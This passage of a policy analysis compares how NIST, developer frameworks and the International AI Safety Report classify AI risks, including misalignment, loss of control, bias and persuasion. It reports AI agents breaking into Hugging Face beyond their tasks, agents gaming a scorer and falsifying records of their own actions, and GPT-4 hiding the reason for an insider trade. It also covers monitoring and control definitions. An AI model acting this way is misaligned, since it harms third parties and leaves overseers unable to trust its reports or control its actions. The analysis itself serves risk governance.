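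In September 2022 the same four researchers and a colleague commented on the second draft of the framework. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) largely defends the draft and asks NIST to keep a passage calling for development and deployment to stop where "catastrophic risks are present". It objects to one change. An earlier draft had told organisations to plan a response to every risk they listed, while the second draft mentioned only the most significant ones. The researchers wanted organisations to make a decision about each risk, even if the decision was to accept it.

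The researchers also proposed adding a question to the Playbook, NIST's companion guide of suggested actions, about what harmful behaviour a system's objective could encourage. A system can meet its literal goal and still do damage, as when a social media algorithm promotes extremist posts because they keep people on the site. Similarly, if the hiring tool's developer trained it to predict whom past managers had hired, it might do so very accurately and rank women low as a result. Although the researchers were worried about catastrophe, their question would also have helped an employer find this ordinary case of bias.

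NIST kept the passage about stopping, in slightly different words. After the framework came out, Barrett and colleagues revised their paper. They welcomed the framework's attention to risks for society as a whole, but found that NIST still treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. That criticism seems fair, because a developer has to decide for itself whether a catastrophic risk is "present". The word fits a hazard such as a leaking chemical tank better than a model that may behave differently once customers start using it.

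### Misalignment in the draft profile

The April 2024 draft of the generative AI profile did mention misalignment, but under human-AI configuration, the category for people who trust a system too much or too little. *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, reproduces a definition that lists over-reliance alongside "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The same category would have covered both a nurse who believed a system's wrong dosage and a model that hid what it was doing.

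In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, asked NIST to split the category. MIRI proposed keeping over-reliance, aversion and emotional entanglement in the existing category and creating a new misalignment category for deception, power-seeking, badly specified goals and the use of agents without proper safeguards. It argued that misalignment can arise without anyone interacting with the system and needs its own tests and precautions.

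MIRI proposed some precautions against loss of control. Testers would act out scenarios in which the AI system worked against the safety measures. Developers would check whether a system could evade or manipulate its own evaluation, and would make sure they could still switch it off even when leaving it on was profitable. They would not assume that a risk was small if nobody could measure it. Few of these precautions would prevent harm from overreliance, such as when a nurse trusts a chatbot too much.

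GovAI researchers reached the same view of the category by applying ordinary risk management. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) pointed out that aversion to automation and deceptive models do different kinds of harm and need different remedies, so a company would struggle to manage them as one risk. They recommended adding six risks to the list, including loss of control. They also wanted NIST to separate risks from "risk drivers", conditions that make other risks worse. Misalignment could be a driver in this sense, since it causes harm, whereas loss of control is an outcome. MIRI's preference for the cause has a practical advantage, because a developer can test for misalignment before losing control of a system.

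The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, wanted NIST to list "takeover risk", in which AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense. It argued that this risk belonged in a document about generative AI because a model that can write an essay can also write a to-do list and begin to act on it. The group expected AI agents to become as common as chatbots within a few years. It thought they would have advantages over people even if they were no smarter, because they can copy themselves in minutes and run on a few cents' worth of electricity.

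Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had replied to an earlier NIST request about the executive order. It named "accidents, misuse or loss of control" as the risks to keep at a level citizens would accept. *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, answered the same request in February. Both organisations then commented on the draft profile, as did METR, Conjecture, Control AI and FAR AI, according to NIST's list of submissions.

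The final profile has no misalignment category, and NIST also removed misalignment and deceptive behaviour from the definition of human-AI configuration, which now covers only how people react to AI. The category is tidier as a result, and the complaint that it mixed unlike things may have contributed to the change. But MIRI had asked NIST to move misalignment, and NIST instead deleted it from the only definition where it appeared.

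Deception appears in the risk descriptions only as a kind of false content. Under confabulation, NIST notes that a model could falsely claim to be human, and calls the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study. This covers a chatbot that makes up a biography for itself, but it does not clearly cover an agent that hides its actions from the people checking them.

In its definition of a dual-use foundation model, the executive order behind the profile gives three examples of serious risk: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Only the first two have entries in the profile. NIST quotes the technical part of the definition in a footnote there but leaves out the examples. The second draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025, includes the clause about evading control, but NIST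 wrote those guidelines about people who misuse models. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had already noted that accidents and misalignment would need separate guidance.

### The evidence then and now

NIST said it left out risks of this sort because its rule was that a risk must have an existing evidence base. That rule applies very differently to the two things that commenters asked for.

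AI takeover did not meet the requirement for an empirical evidence base. No AI system had permanently escaped anyone's control, and MIRI conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. MIRI responded to the charge of speculation by saying that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were monitoring these risks and that leading academics were worried about them. This shows that informed people took the danger seriously, but it is not empirical evidence of the danger.

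The case for counting misalignment as a harm was stronger. In one study that MIRI cites, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway. It could play well but had learned the wrong goal. MIRI's own example was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which anyone could observe in products already on sale. Murray and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

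The effects were small, and the researchers had designed the trading scenario to put the model under pressure. But the results met the standard of evidence NIST applied to biological weapons, and NIST could have listed misalignment and left out takeover while still following its own rule. Tests of the relevant capabilities are the only kind of evidence about takeover that a drafter could have in time to act on it.

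Murray and colleagues suggested that NIST could make its selection of risks clearer by stating a time frame, say 12 or 24 months, and listing only the risks that might have an impact within it. Readers would then know whether an omitted risk was implausible or just further off. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks before the profile was 24 months old, which is just within the longer time frame.

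In the weeks after the break-in, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed that agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. The true number is probably higher. CNAS (2026), a US security policy think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who says that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. Misaligned agents now meet NIST's evidence condition, however it is interpreted.

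### Definitions of losing control

The International AI Safety Report has changed its definition of loss of control with each edition. The interim edition described a future in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once it was clear they were causing harm. The January 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. The 2026 edition also counts cases in which people could regain control, but only at extreme cost.

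Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment or from a person who wants the system to behave that way. Engineers can work on any of the three conditions. For example, better training might change the system's tendencies, and tighter access would limit its opportunities to act on them.

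The January 2025 edition also separated active loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly because they trust it too much or can't follow what it does. This distinction makes NIST's April draft look less muddled than its critics thought, since over-reliance and misalignment can both lead to loss of control. The final profile covers something close to passive loss of control but has no entry for the active kind.

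In the interim edition, some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and a third group thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The January 2025 edition recorded much the same split about the next several years, and the 2026 edition still reports disagreement over how likely it is. Every edition recorded broad agreement that the systems of its day were not capable enough to cause it. Experts disagree mainly about what future systems will tend to do, so tests of current systems can reduce the disagreement only slowly.

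Other definitions have a lower threshold. The EU code refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines loss of control in its *Q&A* (2026) as models diverging from authorised constraints until a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes", a condition that might last only a few hours.

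Some writers grade loss of control by degree instead of setting a single threshold. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts scenarios into three classes of severity, and IST has a scale of warning levels that runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. A scale is more useful than a threshold for incident responders, because they can do little once control is permanently lost. At RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also treat loss of control as a separate class of risk and argue for emergency protocols.

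Some developers name this risk by its outcome and others by its cause. Meta lists loss of control, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind list misalignment. OpenAI tracks neither in its Preparedness Framework, but includes autonomous action and the evasion of safeguards among the research categories. It does list loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, as the EU code requires.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

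In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software packages from one internal repository. On 8 July an agent began to use that repository as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part by 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them.

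Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. One agent handed out much of this work. On 11 July about 700 agents began to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

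METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions, as early reports had said. This matters for classification because tampering with the means of checking is closer to what people fear about loss of control than stealing answers, which is cheating. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. Activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the smaller figures are rough.

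The table below sorts the break-in under each scheme.

| Scheme | Categories that hold it | Categories that do not |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Harm to an organisation, as a security breach | None excludes it, but none describes an AI system acting against instructions |
| Generative AI profile, April 2024 draft | Information security; human-AI configuration, through misalignment and deceptive behaviour | CBRN, privacy and most others |
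| Generative AI profile, final | Information security | Human-AI configuration, which now covers only people's reactions to AI |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malfunctions, in a broad sense | Cyberattacks, which come under malicious use; loss of control, because people regained it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity, as evidence of what the models can do; the research categories, for evading safeguards | AI self-improvement |
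| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons |
| EU code | Cyberattacks; loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents | CBRN; harmful manipulation |

Under the final profile, the break-in counts only as a security problem. The security entry would lead a company to consider outsiders who use AI to attack others, and attacks on its own AI systems. Neither would have prompted OpenAI to ask whether agents under test might attack a third party. Anyone planning the test with the April draft would at least have seen the word "misalignment".

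The International AI Safety Report's category for loss of control describes the right kind of event but requires an outcome that did not occur, since the agents did not stop people from ending their runs. They did meet all three of Bengio's conditions to some degree: they could break into another company's systems, they were inclined to do so when a task was impossible, and the shared repository gave them the chance to organise. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* nevertheless counts the break-in as an indication of loss of control, and notes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the agent inside its infrastructure.

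As with the hiring tool, there are several correct descriptions of the event, and each suggests a different fix. Someone who runs benchmarks would blame the impossible tasks and remove them. A security engineer would point to the repository, which doesn't isolate its users from one another. Someone who trains models would ask why so many agents attacked another company rather than accept a failing score. Removing the impossible tasks would have eliminated most of the motive that week, but agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work, where no one can screen them out in advance.

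The break-in also came from inside a developer, before any customer was involved. In a later comment, Apollo Research asked NIST to address threats from advanced agents that AI companies use internally, especially to automate their own research. Frameworks that start from a product and its users can easily miss these threats.

### NIST's work on incidents

NIST has since come closer to addressing loss of control through its work on incidents, though that work began with a narrower focus on system failures. At the agency's workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides, quoted the White House's AI Action Plan on the need to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". An agent that breaks into another company has not failed in the same way as a power grid controller that crashes.

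In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defined an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's limits. SI is the agencies' new term for AI. The break-in fits this definition well.

The workshop findings followed on 2 November. They cover harms from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions", the last of which has no equivalent among the International AI Safety Report's three headings. It includes systems that work very well at something nobody asked for, which "malfunction" describes poorly. But the wording comes from a report of workshop participants' views, so it isn't a formal classification.

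NIST plans to use the findings to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers. Those guidelines are for dealing with incidents, whereas organisations use the profile's list to decide which risks to assess beforehand. A company that followed both could have a plan for responding to an attack by its own agents without ever having listed such an attack as a risk.

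## Bias and discrimination

The frameworks treat bias and loss of control in almost opposite ways. NIST has covered bias since 2023, while the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias in 2026 and most large developers leave it out of their severe-risk frameworks. Few people deny that AI systems can discriminate, but there is disagreement about when a difference between groups counts as a harm and whether harm from individual lending or hiring decisions belongs on the same list as weapons and cyberattacks.

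### Sources of bias and kinds of output

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* makes "fair, with harmful bias managed" one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It offers no formula for fairness because ideas of what is fair differ across cultures and applications. NIST adds that removing bias does not guarantee fairness. A hiring tool could reject qualified men and women at the same rate and still exclude a blind applicant whose screen reader can't open the test.

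The framework distinguishes systemic, computational and human-cognitive bias, all of which, under its definitions, can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The hiring tool could involve all three. If the employer has spent decades promoting mainly men, its records will show mainly men succeeding, which is systemic bias. If only one in twenty applicants in the training data was a woman, the tool may judge women less accurately, which is computational bias. A recruiter who treats a rough score of 62 as exact adds human-cognitive bias. Collecting more women's applications would help only with the computational bias. In a separate publication on bias, NIST observed that most attempts to remedy it focus on computational factors and overlook human and institutional ones.

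NIST's generative AI profile defines the harm mainly by a system's outputs. For example, it reports that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and disabled people when asked for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges. Some still produced stereotypes when prompted for something else.

NIST's profile groups bias with homogenization, its term for overly uniform outputs, because each reinforces the other. An image generator that draws nearly every judge as an elderly white man is both biased and repetitive. Many products rely on the same few foundation models, so a skew in one model can reach every product built on it. The profile covers excessive trust in automated systems under human-AI configuration, so a recruiter's overreliance on a job candidate's automated score belongs mostly in that category.

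### Harm compared with what

The choice of baseline complicates judgments about bias as well as marginal risk. In the profile's footnote on baselines, NIST acknowledges that the right baseline can be hard to choose when the harm is a disparity between groups, and that people may disagree about whether a disparity is a harm at all. NIST says it therefore highlights cases in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system, because the result is then "unambiguously a harm of the system".

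Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply to a bank for loans, and all of them would repay. The table shows how many would get a loan from the bank's loan officers, from the AI model that replaces those officers, and from another model the bank could have bought.

| Who decides | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 700 | 500 | 20 percentage points |
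| The bank's AI model | 850 | 600 | 25 percentage points |
| The alternative model | 770 | 690 | 8 percentage points |

The bank's model benefits group B compared with having no AI, because its members get 100 more loans. But it leaves them at a disadvantage to group A, and the gap is wider than it was under the loan officers. Group B also gets 90 fewer loans than it would under the alternative model, even though the alternative would have approved slightly more people overall.

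Whether the gap widened depends on how the bank measures it. As a ratio, it stayed about the same, with group B's approval rate at about 71% of group A's under both the loan officers and the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, warned NIST in *NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024) that a single measurement is unlikely to capture every aspect of fairness that matters. It wanted developers to document the idea of fairness they had in mind and the exact formula they used.

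Group totals can also hide individual losses. Suppose the model rejects 60 members of group B whom the loan officers would have approved, and approves 160 whom they would have rejected. The group gains a net 100 loans, but those 60 people are worse off than they would have been without AI. Since NIST's footnote refers to "someone's situation", they would count as harmed.

NIST's baseline suits a document about well-established harms, but it would be a poor way to judge a particular system. It is most lenient where people used to discriminate most, since a model can easily improve on very biased loan officers. It also gets harder to apply over time, because once banks have relied on models for ten years, nobody will know whom a loan officer would have approved.

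The footnote describes how NIST chose its examples and does not limit the profile's definition of bias. Some of the examples don't clearly fit the footnote. A magazine that uses an image generator might print too few pictures of female judges, but it might have chosen equally unrepresentative stock photographs before. NIST is more careful when it discusses differences in performance between languages. A chatbot that works worse in Welsh than in English may still be better than no chatbot, but NIST notes that people may wrongly assume it works equally well for everyone and end up worse off than without it.

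Lenders also have reason to consider the alternative model. NCRC Innovation Council's *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, signed by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) and lending technology companies, says that US credit and housing law requires searching for "Less Discriminatory Alternatives". The letter argues that AI can make these searches more efficient and credit models more inclusive, though it says generative AI had no known use of this kind in lending. The companies have a commercial interest in that argument, but the table supports part of it, since the bank would learn of the 90 lost loans only by looking for another model.

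The hiring tool is just as hard to classify. It wrongly rejects 45 of 100 qualified women and 15 of 100 qualified men. If the recruiters it replaced rejected 50 of those women, the tool has helped women slightly compared with no AI, but it still rejects qualified women at three times the rate of qualified men.

### What civil rights groups asked for

In 2024, the main opportunities for civil rights and community groups to comment were a general request for information about President Biden's executive order, with replies in February, and the consultation on the draft profile. NIST lists comments on the draft from the research institute Data & Society, Queer in AI, EPIC, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which commented jointly with NCRC.

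Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (February 2024) asked NIST to encourage developers to involve historically marginalised communities before deploying generative AI. An assessor can list the people affected by a tool built for one purpose, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. Data & Society therefore recommended workshops, public audits and impact assessments to find harms that developers would miss.

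Data & Society also warned against relying on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can show which of two models scores higher but gives little evidence of whether either is suitable for a particular job. The data behind benchmarks can also be harmful. Data & Society cited ImageNet, a well-known image collection that included bigoted labels.

CDT was concerned that if organisations gave priority to harms that affect the most people, they would keep underinvesting in addressing harms to small, already marginalised groups. It also pointed out that a tool built to scan CVs has an obvious risk of employment discrimination, but the developer of a foundation model usually can't see how customers will adapt it.

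Both of the harm typologies that EPIC recommended to NIST cover discrimination. Joy Buolamwini's separates lost opportunities, such as jobs and housing, from economic losses, such as more expensive credit, and from social stigma. EPIC proposed changes to seven of the categories in NIST's draft, but bias was not one of them.

The final profile only partly met these requests. It covers poor performance in less common languages, which Data & Society had raised in February. Under data privacy, it also mentions "representational" harms (how a system portrays people) and "allocative" harms (who gets something, such as a loan). This distinction is close to the one in Buolamwini's taxonomy, but NIST did not reorganise the twelve risks around it.

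Writing in Tech Policy Press, Serena Oduro of Data & Society criticised NIST's final version for its less specific actions on bias. She accepted that NIST had to shorten such a long draft, but not that it should cut this material. The final version does recommend continuous monitoring of a system's effects on different parts of the population.

Oduro also argued that bias should not have a separate category, because it contributes to many other harms. Sexual deepfakes, for instance, are partly a form of violence against women, and NIST's entry on abusive content notes that such images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities. Treating bias as part of every risk would encourage more notes like that, but it could leave no one responsible for testing whether a lending model discriminates. It seems safer to keep the category and mention unequal effects under other risks, as NIST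 does.

By 2026, the White House had told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, while civil rights groups were asking for more explicit requirements in other NIST documents. In March, the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked for two kinds of test in areas such as housing, lending and employment in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The first checks for disparate treatment, where a model gives different answers about people who differ only in race, sex or another protected characteristic, and the second checks for disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group.

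The Alliance had tried out the draft guidance by having several language models recommend homes to potential buyers and checking for racial steering, the practice of directing people to different neighbourhoods according to their race. It concluded that the evaluators' initial choice of what to measure matters most, because a well-run test of the wrong thing will still miss discrimination. People who checked the raw data also found made-up answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't report how often the models steered buyers, so it is better evidence about the tests than about the models.

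### Measuring bias in models

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had a section on bias. It described general-purpose systems that were biased with respect to race, gender, culture, age, disability and political opinion, and warned that developers might have to give up some accuracy or privacy to reduce bias. The 2026 edition has no such section, so readers have to look elsewhere for current measurements, including in developers' system cards.

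OpenAI and Anthropic both used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) in system cards they published in 2025. A typical BBQ question describes two people, such as a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which one was uncomfortable with the technology. In one version, the text does not give the answer, so the model should say it cannot tell. In another, the text makes clear that it was the grandson, which helps identify both models that follow the stereotype despite the evidence and models that refuse to answer anything.

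BBQ is easy to run and repeat, but a good score does not show that a model will treat job applicants equally. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had leading models screen job candidates. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, with the models favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

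*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a partly different result. Models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomised details. Women again received higher scores, but Black men received lower scores than similarly qualified candidates. The paper estimates that these biases could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The direction of bias evidently depends on the model and the test, so employers cannot safely assume they know which group a tool will disadvantage.

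Comparisons of average scores can also miss harmful answers to particular people. According to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026), the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD reported that Meta's Llama 4 had recommended conversion "therapy", which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A test that compared the average helpfulness of answers to gay and straight users could easily miss such a recommendation. GLAAD also found that automated moderation suppressed legitimate LGBTQ content.

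### Whether bias belongs among severe risks

Developers have several reasons to deal with bias outside their severe-risk frameworks. One is that the law already forbids much of it. In the United States, for example, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, two policy organisations, have argued that housing regulators could act against AI discrimination under existing laws. No comparable body of law covers AI systems that escape human control. A developer could reasonably reserve its framework for dangers that nobody else is responsible for.

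But people can use discrimination law only if they know or suspect that someone has discriminated against them. The women the hiring tool rejected see only their own rejections, not the 15% rate for men. Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that a model trained on old records is especially likely to produce.

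Developers can also argue, as in the debate over the EU code, that customers should do the testing, but customers can't always fix what they find. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias they found to below 2.5% by changing how the models processed information about race and gender internally. When an employer rents access to a commercial model, usually only the developer can make such a change.

Supporters of a separate treatment also point out that bias does its damage gradually and that people can often put it right. For example, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another. But applying elsewhere helps much less when employers share a model. Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each using a different tool that wrongly rejects 45% of qualified women. If the tools' errors are unrelated, she has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of ten rejections. If all ten use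 the same tool and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 45%.

Both cases average 4.5 wrongful rejections per woman, so they would count as equally serious under a threshold based on total damage. Yet with the shared tool, about 450 out of every 1,000 qualified women would get no interviews. Real tools fall between these extremes, since employers set different requirements and adapt the software. Some vendors operate on a very large scale. The software company Workday, which denies allegations of age discrimination in a lawsuit, told a US court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software over the period in question.

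CDT's warning about small groups also applies to thresholds for total damage. If a model caused each member of a minority of 100,000 people to lose $60,000, the total would be $6 billion, or 3% of the lowest figure that could meet OpenAI's financial threshold. Losses of that size could financially ruin everyone in the group without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

These are good reasons for developers to make firmer commitments on bias, but the capability thresholds in their frameworks would be an awkward way to do it. A model does not need a particular level of skill to discriminate, and a more capable model may discriminate less. Developers would do better to set a maximum gap between groups in realistic hiring and lending tests, and to promise not to sell a model for those uses until it passes. They could adopt this rule without having to show that a biased model might kill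 thousands of people. The National Fair Housing Alliance suggested something similar when it asked NIST to class discriminatory outputs as "worst-case behavior" that evaluators must check for wherever civil rights law applies.

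## Misinformation and manipulation

The frameworks' entries on misinformation cover at least three problems. A chatbot that tells a voter the polls close at nine o'clock, when they close at eight, has made a false statement that nobody intended. A campaign worker who uses a chatbot to write a fake notice from the election office is spreading false content on purpose. A chatbot that talks a voter out of supporting a candidate has changed a belief, possibly without saying anything untrue.

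These harms need different remedies. A developer can train a model to admit when it doesn't know a polling station's closing time, but that won't stop a campaign worker from using the model to write a fake polling notice. Fact-checkers can expose the fake notice, but they have nothing to correct if a chatbot persuades a voter with accurate facts that all favour one side.

| Document | A model's own false statements | False content people spread on purpose | Changing beliefs or behaviour |
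|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Confabulation | Information integrity | No entry of its own; human-AI configuration covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Reliability challenges | Influence and manipulation | Influence and manipulation; risks to human autonomy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked since April 2025 |
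| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Not listed | Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations | Harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not listed | Mostly outside the definition of harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta's framework | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| EU code, compulsory risks | Not listed | Harmful manipulation, as OpenAI applies it | Harmful manipulation |

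In this table, NIST has entries for both kinds of false content but none for persuasion, while the developers that have any entries list manipulation.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which of its five criteria the risks fail to meet.

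Persuasion could in principle cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it. If a campaign led a million people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, and one in 200 of them died as a result, the 5,000 deaths would qualify. The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable looks like a better reason than severity for excluding persuasion, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Even so, an election happens on one day, and a government that wins through manipulation may stay in office for years after voters have changed their minds.

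OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the misuse investigations that partly replaced the category include finding and disrupting influence operations. OpenAI also helps to steer C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and has supported bills in Florida and California on the origin of AI content. These measures mostly address false content and customers who break the rules, and knowing where an image came from does not help against a chatbot that persuades people by arguing well.

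Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision on persuasion in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or under an authoritarian government. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of CDT worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

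An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is less clearly bad than help with a weapon and harder to test for before release. Goldman and Kahn note that persuasion can also do good, citing research in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But Radsch's objection still holds, because a threshold based on total deaths or damage doesn't account for who is most easily persuaded.

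Persuasion was still off that list in November 2026, but because of the EU code, OpenAI again covers the subject, as harmful manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes this risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes election interference in it.

Listing manipulation has had few consequences so far. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring models after release may handle manipulation better than testing them beforehand. A model could therefore do extremely well on a persuasion test without reaching a higher tier in either of OpenAI's frameworks.

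Goldman and Kahn report that members of the European Parliament objected to the draft code partly because testing models for disinformation had become voluntary. The compulsory entry on manipulation doesn't fully address this objection, since a provider could test whether its chatbot changes minds in conversation and never check how readily it writes fake news articles.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

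Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind did the opposite. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm.

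The company explained briefly that the new level "builds on and operationalizes research we've done" into how generative AI manipulates people, so it apparently added the category partly because it now had some way of measuring it. A representative told Axios that there was a new set of evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described a later study that measured how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). Participants either had no AI or talked to a model, which in some cases was explicitly instructed to steer them.

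Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the category but marks it as exploratory. Google DeepMind says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent" and that the harm would develop at a "lower velocity", leaving room for society to defend itself. OpenAI could have made the same points, but under its criteria a slow harm usually doesn't qualify. Google DeepMind lists the harm and treats its slowness as a reason not to demand the most expensive security. Its approach seems better here because the company can change its safeguards as evidence comes in without first having to argue about whether manipulation belongs on the list.

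The definition is narrow, though. The change in beliefs has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so it would not cover someone who reads a planted article and never uses the chatbot. It also covers only misuse by "threat actors", a term that doesn't fit well for a company that quietly adjusts its own chatbot. The definition doesn't specify the high-stakes contexts, so outsiders can't tell which conversations the company has in mind, and the complaint in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* about reliance on internal judgement applies strongly here.

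### AI against expert persuaders

There is now good evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

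| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

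In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, since their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. A persuasive model that confabulates could therefore mislead people even if its deployer wanted to be honest. This risk is easy to miss when separate teams handle persuasion and confabulation.

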